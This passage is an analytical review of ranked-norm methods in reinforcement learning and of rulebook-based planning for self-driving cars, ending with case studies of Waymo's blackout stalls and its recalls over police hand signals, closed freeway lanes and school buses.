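The two results are compatible. On a known map with finitely many policies, any two policies that differ in risk differ by at least some minimum amount, and a designer can choose M to suit it. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise allow that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A designer who does not know where the agent will work can express the preference only through the ranking. The agent then has to compare lists of numbers entry by entry, in order, as the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 for preferences that meet the other three conditions. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to MDPs. With one class of intolerable outcomes, each list needs two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the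 reward.

They also show that agents with ranked objectives keep a property of ordinary MDPs. If the model is finite and the agent discounts the future, one fixed, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. This can fail in a constrained MDP. Suppose a robot is allowed a risk of at most 0.5 per cent and can take a slow route with no risk or a fast one with a 1 per cent risk. Its best policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, which gives an overall risk of exactly 0.5 per cent.

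### A car that never leaves the garage

The main objection to a strict ranking is that the smallest gain on a higher norm outweighs any gain lower in the ranking. The delivery robot that never leaves its doorway illustrates this. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues make the same objection using a self-driving car that stays in the garage because every journey carries some risk of a collision. The problem is hard to see in the merchant's forest because little there is left to chance. The game allows attempts to escape from bandits to succeed sometimes, but in these experiments they always fail.

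Discounting makes a later violation count for less, so an agent that cannot avoid breaking its top norm improves its score by delaying the violation. Under a strict ranking, even a one-step delay would justify breaking every lower-ranked norm.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ranked objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The usual remedy is to loosen the ranking with some slack. Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, a method they presented in 2026, write the idea as

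Πᵢ₊₁ = { π in Πᵢ : best Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ }

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's score on objective i and εᵢ is the slack. A policy survives a round if it comes within εᵢ of the best score. A threshold works similarly but fixes the acceptable level in advance, for example "at most ten collisions per million trips", whatever the best achievable level is.

Slack lets the car leave the garage, but the car will then use up the slack for very little benefit. Suppose careful driving causes one collision per million trips, hurried driving causes nine, and the threshold is ten. Both policies pass, so a car that ranks punctuality next will hurry, accepting nine times the risk to save a minute. A policy with eleven collisions fails even if it is the only one that keeps every lower norm. A threshold, unlike a weight, doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, so it makes sense only where differences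 below it don't matter.

In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues loosened the ranking differently. They scored each policy by its compliance with every norm, multiplied the scores by powers of a base b, and kept b small. With b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten points on the norm ranked just below it. An optimiser tried 100 sets of punishments and kept the set whose policies scored best, which avoided the convex hull calculation. On the merchant's map, this search found the same policy as the 2025 algorithm, with different weights.

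They also applied it to a version of Pac-Man in which the agent had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, while a lower-ranked norm banned eating ghosts at all, so the ideal was to eat exactly one. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average and missed the deadline in about 4 per cent of games. Agents trained without norms ate 3.6 ghosts and missed the deadline in 73 per cent. With the same punishments but a different algorithm, DQN, agents missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. Punishments weighted to enforce a ranking with one algorithm may therefore fail with another, even in the same maze.

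When the team varied b for a related set of norms, a stricter ranking only slightly improved compliance with the higher norm and led to many more violations of the lower one.

### Learning safety first from recorded data

The merchant could break norms while it was learning, which is unacceptable for a real car. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network only on recorded behaviour. In the first phase, the network learns to minimise a safety cost. In the second, it learns to earn more reward while keeping the cost below a threshold κ. If there are several ranked costs, each gets its own phase, in order of importance. Throughout, the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the data contain no evidence about very different actions.

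The second phase could make the network forget what it learned in the first, so Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty for cost, with a weight λ that adjusts itself:

λ ← max { 0, λ + step size × (measured cost − κ) }

The weight rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. LexiSafe still uses weights, but the algorithm adjusts them using the threshold the designer chooses.

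Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost after the safety phase exceeds κ by at most an error term that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. They prove a similar bound on how much less reward the final policy earns than the best one. To bring both errors below ε, the number of recorded steps must grow in proportion to T⁴/ε², where T = 1/(1 − γ). With their discount factor of 0.995, T is 200 and T⁴ is 1.6 billion, so the formula is more useful for showing how data needs grow than for planning a dataset. The proof also requires the data to cover the situations the new policy will meet, which Yang and colleagues admit is hard to check.

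The cost bound applies to the policy at the end of the safety phase, and the reward bound applies to the policy at the end of training. Neither limits the cost of the final policy, which is the one people would use. For that, Yang and colleagues rely on the penalty and on experiments.

The experiments cover twelve simulated robot tasks with a single safety cost. LexiSafe and LSPC-O, its strongest competitor, both kept their average cost below the threshold on every task. LexiSafe earned slightly more reward, averaging 0.79 against 0.77 on one group of tasks and 0.61 against 0.54 on the other, but it used more of the permitted cost, 65 per cent against 15 and 50 per cent against 23. This trade can be expected from a method that treats everything below the threshold as equally safe.

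The team tested LexiSafe in a driving simulator, first ranking crashes above speeding and then the reverse. Both times, LexiSafe brought the top-ranked cost under control first, then the other, and then increased the reward. A comparison method that used a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for speeding and between 10 and 5,000 for crashes, never reached a comparable level of safety. This is evidence that good weights are hard to find by trial and error, though the team varied only the crash weight.

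### Changing course without hurting a higher objective

Qiu and colleagues enforce the ranking at every step of training. For each objective, they calculate a gradient, the change to the network's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. The algorithm then starts from the lowest objective's gradient and looks for the closest change that, to a first approximation, makes no higher objective worse. Suppose a network has just two parameters, the higher objective's gradient is (1, 0) and the lower one's is (−1, 1). The first component of the lower gradient would make the higher objective worse, so the algorithm removes it and makes the change (0, 1).

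This can stall if a higher objective still needs improvement but the chosen change doesn't improve it. At each update, the algorithm therefore draws a random number N and considers only the top N objectives, so that each objective is regularly the one it tries to improve.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if the objectives are smooth and the steps suitably small, the method converges to a policy that is optimal for the ranking, at least among similar policies. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the change in each objective at each update. The bound can be negative because it subtracts an error term, so an update can still harm a higher-ranked objective, but only by a limited amount.

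The method was tested on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. LPA and LPPO are earlier methods for ranked objectives.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG, always using all objectives | 100 | −12 | 704 |
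| LPPG with random N | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle. With two goals, it also earned more from the higher-ranked one, including after the team swapped their ranks.

Under a strict ranking, however, the full method comes last in the table. It scored 98 on the most important objective and the others scored 100, so the lower-ranked objectives should not count. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration during training and treat the objective as completed. That judgement is sensible, but it introduces a threshold. They needed this slack to decide which method had won, although their algorithm sets the slack to zero by default.

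## Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A designer can easily rank a merchant's two norms strictly, but a car on public roads has to follow traffic law, local custom and its passengers' wishes. Few people could say whether crossing a lane line is worse than passing a parked car too closely. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a format that lets designers leave such rules unranked. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to define how its cars should behave.

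### Scores and unranked pairs

A rulebook compares whole trajectories, which include the motion of everything in the scene, not just the car. Each rule r gives a trajectory x a violation score r(x), which is zero if x keeps the rule and higher for more serious violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above 45. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. No trajectory is ruled out, because the car must choose one even when every option is terrible.

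The rules form a pre-order, in which one of two rules may rank higher, both may have the same rank, or the rulebook may not compare them at all. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, whenever x does worse on one rule, it does better on a more important one. If every rule ranks above or below every other, this is the lexicographic order that the merchant used.

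Suppose a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. The rulebook ranks "do not collide" above "do not cross the double line", so the car swerves.

Another example from Censi and colleagues has four ways of dealing with an obstacle at the side of the road.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
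|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The blockage rule ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are not ranked relative to each other. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not determine whether b or c is better.

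Censi and colleagues defend leaving some pairs of rules unranked with the maxim "good specifications specify little". A regulator may care that the car gets past the obstacle without caring how, and the answer may reasonably differ between Boston and Singapore. A planner still has to pick one trajectory, so the manufacturer has to rank the pairs that the regulator leaves open, as nuTonomy's developers did until the order was total.

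### Making a rulebook more specific

One of the three ways developers can fill in a rulebook is to refine its priorities. For example, ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best of the four trajectories, while the opposite ranking makes c the best. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle ahead. The planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and it crossed the lane line when clearance ranked first.

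Developers can also combine rules of equal rank into one. Otherwise, if one trajectory is better than another on one of these rules and worse on the other, the two trajectories cannot be ranked, just as if the rules were unranked. The combined score can be a weighted sum or any other function that rises whenever either score rises. In one test, the team added a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction to a penalty for sharp turning, and the planned path depended on the relative weight of the two penalties. Weights can therefore still matter within a rank, but they cannot affect the order between ranks.

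Finally, developers can add a rule at the bottom of the order. Censi and colleagues prove that none of the three operations reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A national authority could therefore set the top of the order and let manufacturers complete the rest, without having to check every car's rulebook from scratch.

The guarantee covers only rules added at the bottom of the order, and a rule added higher up can reverse existing verdicts. The paper's examples of regional rules include which side of the road to drive on, which nobody would rank below passenger comfort. Such rules have to be in place before the approved order is fixed, and there may be many of them. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and the team estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen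 ranked groups.

### Comparing trajectories by their worst score

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, give up unranked pairs so that a controller can use the order directly. They sort the rules into ranked classes and score violations from 0 to 1. They compare two trajectories by the highest class in which each breaks a rule, and prefer the trajectory for which that class is lower. If the class is the same, they prefer the trajectory with the smaller worst score in that class.

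In their example, clearance from parked vehicles ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the class below, and comfort comes last. Trajectory a loses to b and c because only a passes too close to a parked vehicle. Both b and c break rules in the middle class, but b wins because its worst violation score there is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for c. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) has an earlier version of the example with scores of 0.35 and 0.4, where b still wins because the size of the gap doesn't matter.

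Scoring a class by its worst breach has odd effects. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.3 on both lane keeping and speed, and another scores 0.4 on lane keeping and 0 on speed. The first ranks higher, although its scores add up to 0.6 and the other's to 0.4. If two trajectories both score 0.4 on lane keeping, a speed score of up to 0.4 doesn't change the combined score, and comfort decides between them. Censi and colleagues would not allow this aggregation, because the combined score can stay the same when one of the two breaches gets worse. As with the delivery robot's weights, the result also depends on how the designers scale each breach.

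### Relaxing the lowest rules first

The controller that Xiao and colleagues built first looks for steering and acceleration that keep every rule. It expresses the rules through control barrier functions, the theory behind the filter on the F-16. If it finds no solution, it allows breaches of the lowest class, at a penalty, and tries again. With three classes numbered from the bottom, it relaxes these sets in turn:

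none, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}

The controller stops at the first set of relaxed classes that gives a solution, so it relaxes the top class only after trying every combination of lower classes. With N classes, this can take 2ᴺ attempts. Within a relaxed set, the controller minimises a weighted sum, with larger weights for higher classes. The strict order therefore protects the rules still in force, while the weights determine how far the car breaks the others.

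The team tested the controller on three simulated streets with eight rules. On the first, a parked vehicle stuck out into the lane while another car drove alongside. No trajectory satisfied every rule, so the controller relaxed the lowest-ranked one, the minimum speed, and the car slowed down to pass.

On the third street, a pedestrian had just got out of the parked vehicle, and the car stopped behind it instead of driving round. This was correct under the ranking, because stopping broke only the minimum speed rule, which ranked below lane keeping. Xiao and colleagues called the behaviour undesirable and relaxed lane keeping by hand, contrary to their own ranking, after which the car drove round. They suggest adding a rule to reach the destination and ranking it above lane keeping. The fault was that this rule was missing, which no method of resolving conflicts could have fixed.

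The same software can grade a trajectory after the fact, failing it if the software can find a better one. One hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a moving car (a violation score of 0.01) and left its lane a little (0.025). It failed because the software found another that kept its distance from the car, even though that one left the lane slightly more and drove too slowly (0.742). Xiao and colleagues concede that the test may fail too many trajectories over tiny differences, and propose a "provisional pass" for such cases.

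Planning a whole scene in advance took roughly 32 to 48 seconds, because it required two or three attempts, each solving about 400 small optimisation problems at 0.04 seconds per problem. A second version, for use on the road, sees only 20 metres ahead and replans as it goes. Each step took about 0.9 seconds on a desktop computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time.

### One score for the whole hierarchy

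Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided the repeated attempts by turning the ranking into a single number. For N rules, with rule 1 the most important, the score of a trajectory is

R = Σᵢ ( aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × kᵢ + ρᵢ/N )

Here kᵢ is 1 if the trajectory keeps rule i and 0 if it breaks it, and ρᵢ is the margin by which it keeps or breaks the rule, scaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2. The base a must be greater than 2, and the team used 2.01. With three rules, keeping rules 1, 2 and 3 earns about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points respectively. A trajectory that keeps only rule 1 gets 8.12, and one that keeps only rules 2 and 3 gets 6.05. The margins can shift the difference by at most 2.01 points, slightly less than the gap of 2.07.

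The merchant's punishments had to change whenever prices or the map did. This score needs no such adjustment, because it counts a rule only as kept or broken and caps the influence of the margins. As a result, the seriousness of a breach has little effect on the score. If a collision is unavoidable, a trajectory that crashes hard while staying in its lane scores higher than one that crashes gently while crossing a line. A rulebook that scores collisions by their energy would rank the gentler crash higher.

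The planner first generates 7,776 rough trajectories by combining two accelerations with three steering angles, five times in a row, and picks the one with the highest score. In a second stage, it improves that trajectory in small steps. For this stage, Veer and colleagues replaced the score's jump between a broken rule and a kept one with a steep curve, so the planner uses an approximation of the score that the proof doesn't cover. They also can't guarantee that the planner finds the best trajectory. The car carries out the first action and then plans again, which is called "receding horizon" planning.

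In six simulated scenes, planning took 0.09 to 0.11 seconds on average, and the slowest plan took 0.133 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner steered the car into the next lane if there was a gap, and onto the shoulder if there was none. It stopped the car if the car was moving slowly enough.

Veer and colleagues count the stop as a success because their ranking treats crossing a line as worse than driving below the minimum speed. Xiao and colleagues found the same behaviour undesirable. Under this ranking, the car would also wait behind a broken-down vehicle even if the next lane were empty.

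### When the forecast is wrong

All these comparisons depend on what other road users will do. Xiao and colleagues' slower version is given every movement in advance, as is Veer and colleagues' planner. Xiao and colleagues' faster version assumes that visible road users will keep steering and accelerating as they are now. If a pedestrian then steps off the kerb unexpectedly, neither method guarantees that the car will keep its most important rule, or even that any rule it breaks will be the least important one possible. The car can only correct its plan at the next step.

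Limited sight worsens performance even when nobody does anything surprising. On the first street, the version that saw 20 metres ahead scored 0.62 for driving too slowly, a worse score than the 0.44 of the version that knew the whole scene.

Averaging Veer and colleagues' score over several possible futures, an obvious way to handle uncertainty, would undo the ranking. With their six rules for open roads, avoiding a collision is worth 65.9 points and staying off a solid line is worth 32.8. Leaving aside the small margin terms, a planner that maximised the average would accept a collision risk of almost 50 per cent to avoid crossing the line. Veer and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work and suggest expressing it as uncertainty about a trajectory's rank.

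### Who decides the order

Censi and colleagues wanted the rules on safety and liability to be regulated nationally or globally, after an informed public debate. They did not think engineers should settle the most important priorities.

In one test, the team fed the Zoe's planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving towards it. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact was slower. When the rulebook gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which protected the company from blame but made the impact harder.

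German law determines the highest priority in a rulebook. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with autonomous driving functions to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A rulebook that accepted a deadlier crash to avoid blame would be hard to reconcile with the priority on human life. The provision does not rank lane keeping against clearance or set a level of risk to life below which the car can disregard it.

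One could ask drivers how to order the lower-ranked rules. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos of a car driving through the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Participants needed to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes, all in sunshine and without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

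Participants often agreed. More than 90 per cent chose the same video in 763 pairs, but in 180 pairs the split was 60 to 40 or closer. Helou and colleagues combined the judgements into one verdict per pair, and the median participant agreed with these verdicts 84.1 per cent of the time.

Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It matched the crowd's judgements on 78.9 per cent of the remaining pairs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3 per cent after training on the judgements. In one scene, though, the random forest rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 participants judged the opposite. The rulebook excluded that result because it gave the highest priority to avoiding collisions with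 pedestrians.

In another scene, the strict order was the problem. One trajectory strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Under the rulebook, the close pass was better because driving on the correct side ranked higher. All 14 participants chose the video of the car straying over the line. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Designers also use this kind of slack for learning agents.

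### Fitting the order to the situation

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, returned to these judgements with 19 rules in seven groups. They ranked the groups rather than the individual rules, because 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ partial orders. Safety came first, followed by road compliance, such as driving on the correct side. Leaving out the rules on progress and comfort, which they could not test with the data, their order matched the crowd on 80.9 per cent of pairs.

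Disagreement among people can explain only part of the remaining gap, although Chang and colleagues attribute much of it to this. Helou and colleagues had used a small decision tree to fill the gaps in their own rulebook. On the 763 pairs where people nearly all agreed, the combination was right 86.8 per cent of the time and therefore contradicted about 100 near-unanimous verdicts. The random forest got 93.3 per cent of these pairs right, so the violation scores contained information that the ranking did not use.

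Part of the explanation is that the right order depends on the situation. An ambulance on duty may rank progress above staying on the correct side, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. When Chang and colleagues kept safety on top and chose the best order of the other groups for each scene, agreement rose to 86.0 per cent. This figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, because they chose each order using the same judgements they scored it against. They tried every order of those groups, so no reordering below safety could have raised agreement further.

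In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default rule order made the car swerve to gain distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suspect that people did not blame the car for being close to pedestrians who had approached it. A rule that measures only distance cannot account for who closed the gap, whatever its rank.

The results also depend on how a rule measures a breach. When the team checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 verdicts changed and agreement fell by two percentage points, but the order stayed the same.

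### Testing a learned driver

Researchers can also use a rulebook to evaluate a driver that was never given one. Chang and colleagues tested two such drivers in simulation: a planner that follows a set path, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. They used 200 ordinary traffic scenes and 27 based on collision reports from California, and searched each scene for conditions that would make the driver break important rules. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the driver's error, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0, for breaking no rules, to 1, for breaking all of them.

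| Scenes | Path-following planner | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary traffic with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The learned driver did slightly worse in ordinary traffic and much better in near-accidents. Because the search looked for bad cases, these figures are a poor guide to how often either driver would break a rule on a normal day. The error also does not reflect how serious each breach is, so scraping a car counts the same as hitting it at full speed.

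## Robotaxis, dark traffic lights and police hand signals

A rulebook resolves conflicts by ranking the rules in advance. A car can instead leave the decision to a person, either by asking for advice or by obeying someone on the street who has the authority to override the usual rules. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on both, and both went wrong between December 2025 and November 2026. Neither Waymo nor its regulators call these events norm conflicts. They have published only brief descriptions of how the software ranks rules, so any explanation is partly inference.

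### Asking for confirmation at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When a car's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote operator, who can advise on the safest action but does not take over the driving.

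Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in requests. This created a backlog, and the late replies added to congestion on crowded streets. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems, and that requests mounted as it continued into the evening.

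City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Video played at a hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo told the state utilities commission that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

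One can read this as a conflict between two rules: get confirmation when in doubt, and keep the road clear. Normally a car can follow both, because the reply comes quickly. Once replies took minutes, a car waiting in a traffic lane could follow only one. The cars stayed where they were, so the confirmation rule took priority, though perhaps nobody had ever compared the harm of a blocked street with the risk of an unconfirmed crossing.

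### How a short check becomes a long wait

A check that delays one car only briefly can stop a fleet. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote operators, and each check takes an operator 30 seconds. The operators can then answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, or about 17 a minute across the fleet, so the operators keep up easily.

Now suppose that during a blackout each car drives for ten minutes after a reply before it needs another. If all the cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40:

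cars moving = 40 × 10 = 400

cars waiting = 1,000 − 400 = 600

waiting time = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

The check still takes 30 seconds of an operator's time, but the car now waits in the road for 15 minutes. With twice as many operators, 200 cars would still wait two and a half minutes each. If the cars instead requested checks a third as often, they would send at most about 33 requests a minute, which the original 20 operators could handle.

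The ratio of cars to operators in this example is close to the real one. Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency*. The real operators may have had some spare capacity because the blackout didn't affect cars in other cities, but not all 70 would have been on duty at once.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It explained that it had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With its update, the cars receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue, but operators check fewer of the cars' decisions. How much that matters depends on how often an operator would have told a car to wait, which Waymo does not report in its account.

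A designer could also put a deadline on each request. If every car in the invented city stopped waiting after one minute and crossed as it would at any four-way stop, only about 90 cars would be waiting at a time. But the cars would then send about 91 requests a minute and get 40 answers, so more than half of the uncertain crossings would go ahead without confirmation.

### Where the car waits

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and request remote help when uncertain. He saw their trouble during the blackout as an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Management and software are hard to separate here, because the number of remote operators a company needs depends on how readily its software requests help.

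Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car that might otherwise hit something, but stopping in a traffic lane shifts the danger to other people, such as someone waiting for a fire engine stuck behind the car. City dispatchers trying to clear the road called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

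When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it comes to rest in a state engineers call a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set minimum requirements for what counts as one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, might belong in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims. Under the standard he wants, a company could not treat every stop as safe merely because the car is no longer moving.

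Smith also speculates about why the jams happened. The company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a reply to a car in the middle of a jam would have been useless until the car in front had moved. Answering requests in the order they arrived could therefore waste the operators' time. Smith adds that the cars may have rejected whatever the operators recommended. If so, the software overrode the operators, and adding more of them would not have helped.

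Other experts first suspected that the blackout had cut mobile phone service between the cars and the operators. Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog instead, but any emergency that both creates unusual road conditions and damages the phone network could cut off cars that depend on operators' advice when they most need it.

Asking a person for help is still reasonable, because designers cannot foresee every situation and a person may understand a scene that the software has never encountered. It works well when cases of uncertainty are rare and unrelated, since an operator can then usually finish helping one car before the next request arrives. A citywide blackout, however, causes the same uncertainty in every car within hours. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park. This was a better fallback than waiting at the junction, and the cars could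 have used it earlier if the software had treated a long wait as a reason to leave the lane.

### An officer the car could no longer see

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One recall was about police officers directing traffic by hand, and the other was about closed freeway lanes.

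An officer's direction ranks above a traffic light. Police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow instructions instead, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. This ranking is as clear as the one that puts TCAS above an air traffic controller, and the cars followed it at first. But a car that had stopped for an officer's signal might not stay stopped, and could enter the junction without permission, according to a Chinese summary of the regulator's notice, 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The fault affected software older than an update of 17 September 2026.

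The recall followed a collision. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the remedial update to its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

The officer's instruction to stay stopped until waved on has the form "p until q" in temporal logic. To obey it, the software has to remember the instruction even when it cannot see anyone giving it. If the software chose the applicable rule using only what its sensors detected at that moment, a lorry blocking its view of the officer could make it drop the instruction and return to the ordinary rule. That would explain the fault, but it is an inference from the reports, not Waymo's explanation.

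Remembering the instruction creates the opposite risk. The officer might leave without waving the car on, and the car would then block the junction. The designer has to decide how long an instruction holds after the officer leaves. At that point it would be sensible for the car to ask a remote operator, if one is free. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so officers and remote operators can both be in demand at the same time.

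A car can also obey the wrong person. Hogan asks what should happen if somebody who is not a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. Requiring stronger evidence of authority will make the car obey fewer pranksters but ignore more real officers. He also asks what a car should do if the police divert it onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. The car would recognise the officer correctly but could not obey both the officer and the official restriction.

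### A wrong ranking or a missed sign

The other November recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had no software fix for this recall by late November, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

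An earlier recall shows why the fault is hard to repair. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's description, attributes the fault to the cars putting too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

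Changing the ranking can help when a car recognises a closed lane and enters it anyway to avoid something else, but not when the car fails to recognise the closure. Waymo's June update addressed both problems by ranking construction zones higher and improving recognition of them. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, instead of waiting until they were certain. The incidents in October and November show that the update did not solve the whole problem, but not which part failed.

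Waymo also gave its remote operators more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone, which is useful once somebody has noticed the error. But if the car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it detects no problem and does not request help before the car enters. Escalation therefore cannot make up for a failure to recognise the situation unless somebody else is monitoring the car.

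NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the clearest case of a wrong ranking, from a December 2025 recall over school buses. Waymo's cars had to stay stopped while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. They also had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. Some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus was still stopped.

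Both features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Because of the new predictions, the software wrongly classified the car as being in the way, and the wrong priority between the two features then took effect. A faulty ranking can stay hidden until an update to another part of the system creates a situation where it matters.

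Waymo changed the software so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal. The new ranking may have been correct, and the later violations may have had other causes, such as cars failing to detect the lights.

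### The crash record

Waymo's safety figures count strongly in its favour. Its chief safety officer said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Rivers cites a later company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Even when the cars broke a rule, they could usually still avoid obstacles, which may be why there were no reported collisions linked to the faults in the closed-lane and school-bus recalls.

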